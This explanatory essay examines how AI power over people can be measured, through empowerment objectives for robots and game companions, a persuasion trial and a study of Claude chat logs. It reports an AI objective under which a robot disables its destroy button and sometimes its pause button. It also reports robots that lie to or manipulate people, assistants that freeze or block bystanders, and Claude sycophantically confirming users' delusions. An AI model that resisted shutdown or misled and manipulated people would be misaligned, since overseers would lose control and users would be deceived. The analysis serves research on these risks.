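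Empowerment falls when the results of a person's actions depend partly on chance. If a person has two buttons for two lamps, and each button lights the intended lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked. If the lamps come on at random whatever she presses, it is zero. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent also loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour it can't predict accurately, so an agent that only tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid collisions.

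Empowerment can be computed without a list of goals, but in a world without chance it comes close to the forward-looking form of Abizadeh's welcome test. It is then the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about by choosing the right actions, and she would get any one of these if she favoured it.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used empowerment to control a computer-game companion that is an NPC, a character no human plays. Programmers usually write fixed rules for NPCs, and the characters behave foolishly when the game world changes. This companion instead chooses its actions using three quantities, which differ in whose actions they connect to whose observations.

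| Whose actions | Whose observations | What the quantity measures |
|---|---|---|
| The companion's | The companion's | The AI's power-to |
| The player's | The player's | The person's power-to |
| The companion's | The player's | How far the AI can affect the person |

The top row is similar to what AUP measures, although the companion tries to increase it and an AUP agent tries to keep its abilities steady. AUP lacks the quantity in the middle row, which motivates the companion to protect and help the player, according to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018).

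The measure in the bottom row resembles Dahl's M, except that it measures how much the companion's moves could affect the player's observations rather than the player's behaviour. It counts these effects whether or not the player would welcome them. A companion standing beside the player on a bridge could hand over a potion or push the player off, and both possibilities raise the score. A companion that has wandered off can do neither, so a companion trying to maximize the score has a reason to stay close.

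The researchers built a dungeon-game scenario for each of three duties that a companion ought to fulfil, and judged the behaviour by looking at it. This shows that the method can produce something like companionship, but not how often it does. The method is also slow, because the time needed to calculate empowerment grows quickly with the number of moves the calculation looks ahead.

An agent that measures a player's empowerment can be designed to lower it as well as raise it. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) adds a policy that minimises the player's empowerment, which turns the helpful companion into an opponent that adapts its harassment to whatever the game level offers. Alamdari and colleagues similarly note that a malicious designer could set their caring coefficients to reduce other people's wellbeing.

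### Human power as the whole objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose making human power an AI's main objective. They revised the proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They object to empowerment as a measure of power because it has no clear connection with attaining goals, which they regard, citing Lukes, as a key aspect of power. They also object that it doesn't account for people's mistakes and gives no way to combine the empowerment of several people.

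**Goals.** A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the resident is in the garden. For each goal, the robot estimates how likely she would be to reach it if it were hers:

C = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ × (the expected value of C one step later).

C is thus a probability that shrinks with delay. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the problem of different people's scales does not arise. Her individual power, in bits, is

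I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …),

with one term for every goal on the list. The exponent can be any number above 1, and 2 is the one they recommend. Squaring favours reliable results. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, I is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes among them, each C is 1/2, the squares add up to 1, and I is 0.

The robot does not know which goal she has and does not try to find out. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. Each C depends only on what would happen if she had the goal, so the formula applies the forward-looking welcome test to each outcome in turn. The formula also separates power from luck better than a value function does. If someone gets the same result whatever she does, one C is 1, the others are 0, and her power is 0 bits,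 however pleasant the result. If she gets one of four results at random, her power is −2 bits.

The formula would give the old mafia boss hardly any power over the officer's life, though. Only a person's own behaviour varies with the assumed goal, and the boss does nothing, so the killing is equally likely whether his goal is to have the officer dead or alive.

The sum also depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the designers' description of the world has nine states for different arrangements of the cushions in the resident's room and only one state in which she is outside it, and each state is a goal. Locking her in reduces her reachable goals from ten to nine, a loss of 0.15 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem that some goals come in many more variations than others, and consider making every state in the robot's model a goal, which removes the need for a separate list.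 But whoever describes the states still decides how much the cushions count.

What a person can attain depends partly on what she expects. In the 2025 version, the robot first predicts how she would act on each goal, based on her beliefs about other people, including the social norms she expects them to follow. It assumes she expects the robot to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. It also assumes she acts partly from habit and partly by favouring actions that look better to her, without always picking the best. The robot then calculates how likely this behaviour is to reach the goal, given its own plans and its predictions of what other people will do, and her power depends on that likelihood.

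For example, the robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, both look equally bad to her and she presses one at random, even if the robot has a firm plan for each. Her chance of getting the task she wants is 1/2, and her power is log₂ (1/4 + 1/4), or −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a sensible person gets whichever task she wants and has 1 bit of power. Heitzig and Potham say they assume this pessimism to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

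This also changes the case of the locked room. When the robot holds the key, she still has some power to leave if she knows it would open the door when she asked. If it would ignore her, she has none. AUP would not distinguish the two cases.

**Several people.** The robot combines everybody's power at a given moment into

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the people with least power. With ξ at 1, two residents with 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2, so P is 0. If the robot took away one resident's last choice in order to give the other a thousand options, the sum would be 1 + 0.001 and P would be slightly negative. No number of options for the other resident could bring it back to 0. With ξ at 3, the same holds even if seven others gain. For people who have more to start with, trades are possible. Taking one option from someone with twenty is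 acceptable if another person with twenty gains at least two, or if someone with forty gains at least five.

Everyone counts alike, so a designer cannot favour particular people, as caring coefficients allow. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms, one of which requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population change nothing. They admit that the aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it with the idea that each person has some minimal rights. The robot then adds up P over time, giving less weight to the distant future and preferring steady power to large swings.

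The robot maximises the score only *softly*, meaning it takes better-scoring actions more often but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some aspects of power, which a robot might sacrifice if it always chose the highest-scoring action.

### What the robot does

The one experiment, in the 2025 paper, puts a person and a robot on a small board where a locked door blocks the person's way. Any open square could be the person's goal, and the robot doesn't know which one is. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. It did this because the person could then reach more squares, and it received no reward for doors or keys themselves.

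The experiment had only one person on the board, so it doesn't test the formula for combining people. The 2026 paper has no experiments and works out what the robot would do in several toy situations. In one of them, the robot chooses how many options to offer a person. More options help until the person starts making too many mistakes. The best number grows exponentially with β, which measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. It is about e^β − 1, or about six options when β is 2 and nineteen when β is 3. A robot that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

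The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, the robot asks once before it obeys. In the 2025 paper, it asks twice, because the paper's formula leaves out the delay in the first round of questions.

Other results are less reassuring. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. It will usually disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power by ten bits. It leaves the pause button working if the chance that the person presses it at each step is below about one in eleven, and tends to disable both buttons if the chance is higher. The robot treats the person's ability to stop it as one ability among many, and removes it when the others are worth more. Unlike an AUP agent, it gets no penalty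 for the ability it gains by staying on.

The objective contains no term for the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that does research for people, learns a great deal that only a robot can use, and becomes far more powerful than the people. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain too. Bales describes a future in which AIs take the galaxy and people live well on Earth. That future would lower the robot's objective only slightly, unless the list of goals included what becomes of the galaxy.

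### Helping one person at another's expense

Most work on empowerment has one helper and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant is not working for, a patient in Kolodny's sense. The user and the bystander move around a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes. Each walks to a goal square, gets a reward, and then gets a new goal somewhere else. The layouts are random, except that the user always starts where boxes could trap them, so that the assistant has something to help with.

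The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three moves or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander. After training, the bystander was counted as disempowered if their empowerment was lower alongside the trained assistant than alongside one that acted at random. Empowerment was calculated as the information that a person's actions carry about where that person ends up, without searching for the distribution over actions, P(a), that maximises it.

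The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

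The two objectives differ reliably only in the bottom two rows. When the assistant could freeze people, the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already treats the bystander as moving at random, which would explain why the empowerment assistant had less reason to stop them.

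The definition counts any drop, however small, so an assistant that made no real difference to the bystander could seem to disempower them in about half the layouts by chance. This makes the figures between 43 and 61 per cent hard to interpret. The 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence. The results also depend on what the trained assistant is compared with. In some layouts the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. The study counts this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. Someone who compared the trained assistant with having no assistant would call it a failure to help.

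In a plainer case, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the round while the bystander kept trying to get there. The assistant had nothing to gain from the bystander's failure, but its objective contained only the user's empowerment, so it had no reason to move. Raising the user's power-to left the bystander with less.

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which the walkers needed a key. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An assistant that maximised the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose. Yang and colleagues note that their method does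 not specify how much weight each person should get. Heitzig and Potham's formula does, but nobody has yet published a test of it with more than one person. Both approaches also require the AI to know who is present and what each person can do, which gets harder with every additional bystander.

### When the options stay and the wishes change

Apart from the companion's influence on what the player observes, these formulas count an effect on a person mainly as a change in what that person can bring about or expect to get. They count the effect on the bystander because walking no longer gets them anywhere, and the effect on the resident because she can't leave her room. This covers a lot of what people fear from machines, but an AI could also do something to a person that leaves all her abilities intact.

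Suppose that instead of locking the door, the household robot talks to the resident every morning about falls and burglars until she no longer cares to go out. She could still walk to any of the eight rooms or into the garden. Her empowerment is unchanged because it depends on what her actions would lead to, not on which of them appeal to her. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't change either, because C for the garden is the chance that she would get there if she wanted to.

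Under *Be Considerate*, the result depends on which of her wishes the value functions express. If they express her old wish for walks, the robot's talk lowers her expected reward, and the robot's reward falls as well. If the designers update them to her new wishes, the robot can gain by making her easy to please, since a person who wants only to sit in her chair is very likely to succeed.

Heitzig and Potham can answer that their robot gains nothing by changing the resident's wishes, because her actual wishes never enter its calculation. This is an advantage over any formula that rewards an AI for satisfying people. But it protects her only as long as human power is the robot's whole objective. The 2026 paper also suggests using the measure as a limit, within which the robot helps a particular person with whatever they want. If the robot's task is to keep the floors clean and the resident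 keeps walking across them, talking her out of her walks would help with the task and stay within the limit.

If the robot falsely tells her that the garden door is locked, she won't try it, and her chance of reaching the garden falls. Heitzig and Potham's measure does count that loss, while her empowerment stays the same, because the door would still open if she pushed. But some falsehoods can also raise their measure. They expect the robot to mislead people about one another's behaviour when the truth would leave them with less power. For example, each villager might help repair the well only if the others seem likely to help. A robot that falsely told each of them that the rest had agreed would get the well repaired and increase everyone's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe others will do and what those others will actually do. This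 would discourage the lie about the well but not the morning talks, which may contain no false statements about anyone.

On the outcome tradition's account, the resident who has stopped going out hasn't lost any power, because she can still get everything she could get before. But the robot has got her to behave as it intended, which Gilabert would call power over her. Dahl's M measures this, while a sum of her own abilities doesn't. If the talks raise the probability that she stays in from 0.1 to 0.8, M is 0.7.

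M would also be 0.7 if a doctor had truthfully told her that she had a weak heart and should rest. Most people would want a measure to treat the doctor and the robot differently, but neither her options nor the size of the change in her behaviour can distinguish them.

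## Persuasion trials and chat logs: two measurements of an AI's effects on people

People consult AI systems about their politics, health and marriages. Researchers have measured the effects of AI on people in two ways. In persuasion trials, they choose an outcome, such as a donation to charity, instruct an AI to bring it about and measure how far it succeeds. In studies of chat logs, they take ordinary conversations, in which they gave the AI no target, and judge how many could leave the user with false beliefs or regrets.

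### A trial with a target

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned person or AI who argued for the proposal, without being told which it was. Afterward they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

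The human persuaders were highly selected. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them came back for a second attempt after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
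|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over it, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

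In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. The experiment compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. A revised version puts the AI's lead over the canvassers at 14.7 pence instead of 10.8. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

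The effect doesn't seem to last. In September 2026, typically four and a half months after the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donors and non-donors another £1 and could no longer detect any difference in what they gave. The changes in political attitudes had also shrunk a lot, whoever had persuaded them. The participants were paid to have a typed conversation with a stranger, and £1 is a small amount to give away. Humans may do better face to face, or with people who already trust them.

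### What the trial measures

Dahl had to guess the two probabilities in his formula for his example of Jones and the book, but a randomised trial estimates them. Here x is giving something to the charity, and w is sending the AI instead of a canvasser. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, so M is 0.06 on average. Nobody goes through both conversations, so the trial can't give M for any particular person. The AI may have put a few people off giving, which Dahl would call negative power over them.

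The trial measures whether the AI could bring about an outcome in people that the researchers chose in advance. This is the kind of power the policeman has when he turns the traffic. The donation figure doesn't include any other effects the AI had, such as leaving some participants lonelier or fonder of chatbots.

Abizadeh's welcome test also needs somebody who favours the outcome. We don't have to decide whether a language model favours anything, because the people who write its instructions do. A charity that used this AI would want donations and act to get them because it wanted them, much like the undercover officer with the wallet. The trial therefore measures a power that the AI gives to whoever instructs it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI could strengthen organisations that already have the most resources, but could also help small charities and activists compete with richer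 rivals if it becomes cheap. Even with equal access, they add, the companies that supply the systems could gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

But Gilabert's definition also requires the ability to prevent the outcome. An AI that can win support for the monarchy can probably also reduce it, but this experiment doesn't show that, because all the persuaders argued for the proposals.

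Participants lose a few pence on average. They can still refuse the next request, so on the outcome tradition's account they are as powerful as before. A theorist who starts from affecting people would want to know whether they were misled. The accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. A 13-point change gets the same score whether true or false claims produced it.

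### Rating conversations that had no target

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that users had with Claude, an AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded those with little bearing on the research question, such as coding requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations, without reading the conversations themselves.

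They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her toward any of these. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

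A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the model rated each conversation's potential to have such an effect. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the AI lets a small error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion. For values and actions, the rating rises as the user leaves more of her moral judgement or decisions to the AI. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting that she had sent a message Claude wrote.

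The first three columns of figures in the table come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and employed two of the four researchers.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

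These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In the worst cases about beliefs, Claude seldom made things up. More often, a user voiced a suspicion, such as that colleagues were spying on him, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user then voiced a larger one. In the cases about actions, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or an employer and seemed to send them unchanged. Anthropic concludes that the problem arises "not from Claude pushing in a certain direction" but from people giving up their own judgement while Claude goes along with it.

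### What the raters could not observe

The raters saw one conversation at a time. If a user ended her marriage the following week on Claude's advice, the transcript would not show it unless she returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The "none found" result for value judgements is also weak evidence, because a person who has adopted somebody else's values may never notice, and so never mention it.

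A more basic gap is that the study had no control group. The man who thought his colleagues were spying on him might have become just as convinced by talking to a friend or brooding alone. In Dahl's terms, the logs give at best the probability of x given w, without the probability of x in the absence of w to subtract from it. So although the study is about affecting people, its rates estimate how often Claude *could* have affected someone.

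The ratings are rough. The researchers compared them with human labels on fifty conversations, and the model matched the human rating in 74 per cent of cases and came within one step of it in 96 per cent. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to check a rate of 1 in 1,300. The model rated only about 1,140 conversations severe for beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 150 of those it examined, errors would make up nearly two thirds of the severe ratings, and a check on fifty would probably have missed them all.

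A severe rating doesn't mean the greatest harm, either. The model's instructions give a "moderate" rating to an invented case in which a patient with advanced cancer gives up chemotherapy for coffee enemas with the AI's repeated encouragement. They give a "severe" rating to an AI that praises someone's belief in a worldwide conspiracy. The model has to look first at how often the AI misled the user as well as how much was at stake, and then adjust for how confidently the AI spoke and how far the user resisted.

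### Is this power?

On the outcome tradition's account, Claude exercised no power over these users, because nobody wanted them to believe that their colleagues were spies. The false beliefs were a by-product of Claude's tendency to please users, and they fail the welcome test for the same reason as the almsgiver's robbery. Anthropic is like the drug company that only wanted to sell a working medicine. It does have some power over the rate of such conversations, because it could presumably lower that rate by training Claude to disagree more often.

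Theories that define power as affecting people can apply the word more freely. If the conversations really changed what users did, Dahl would call that power whatever anyone intended. Lukes in 1974 would also have required that the change harm users' interests and that somebody could have found out about the harm. Anthropic could find out, and its researchers have now published the figures, so the argument from unintended harm applies here too. Forst would still not call it power, because nobody intended the change.

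Whether the *user* has lost power, as "disempowered" implies, is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues write that their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and that the woman with the forest could still submit a comment of her own. If so, the outcome tradition would say that she has lost no power and that the term is misleading. But it would say that many false beliefs do reduce a person's power. The cancer patient wants to live and the hospital would still treat him, but because he trusts the enemas, wanting to live no longer leads him to the treatment. By the welcome test, he has lost much of his power to recover.

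A changed value judgement is different, because the person keeps all her options and only her wishes have changed, as with the resident who stopped wanting to go out. A theorist of power-over can say that she has still lost a decision that was her own. But the study's definition doesn't require that anyone took it from her. Someone who misreads a map has an inaccurate belief, and so is situationally disempowered even if nobody misled them.

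The study also leaves out effects on anyone but the user. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote has affected her, which makes her the patient in Kolodny's formula. If the message gets him what he wanted, he has also effected an outcome with Claude's help. Sharma and colleagues leave such effects, where one person uses an AI to disempower another, to future work.

### Why neither number can replace the other

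An assistant could score high on one measure and low on the other, so the low rates in the chat logs do not show that AI systems have little power over people, and the trial results do not show that ordinary chats change people's minds by 13 points. Imagine an assistant that agrees with whatever its user says. Told to argue for the monarchy, it would back down at the first objection and score close to zero in the trial, but its chat logs would be full of delusions it had confirmed. Now imagine another that argues very well when instructed to and is otherwise careful and frank. It would score high in the trial, and its logs would look harmless until somebody changed its instructions.

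In the trial, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal, and by 3.7 points among those already fairly favourable. In the logs, the danger to users' beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what they already suspected. Changing an opponent's mind and encouraging a believer are different abilities, so a measure of one can miss the other.

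User approval doesn't connect the two figures either. In a separate sample of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, approval was above average both for those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average only for conversations with signs that the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, and those signs often included regret.

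The persuasion trial has both a target and a control group, and the chat logs have neither. Researchers could separate these two differences by randomly assigning people either to use an assistant with no instructions to persuade them or to go without it, and comparing the groups later. That would properly measure how the assistant affects people. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Authenticity is harder to ask about than well-being. To find out whether someone's values are still her own, a researcher would need to know what they would have been without the assistant, and a control group can show that only as an average.
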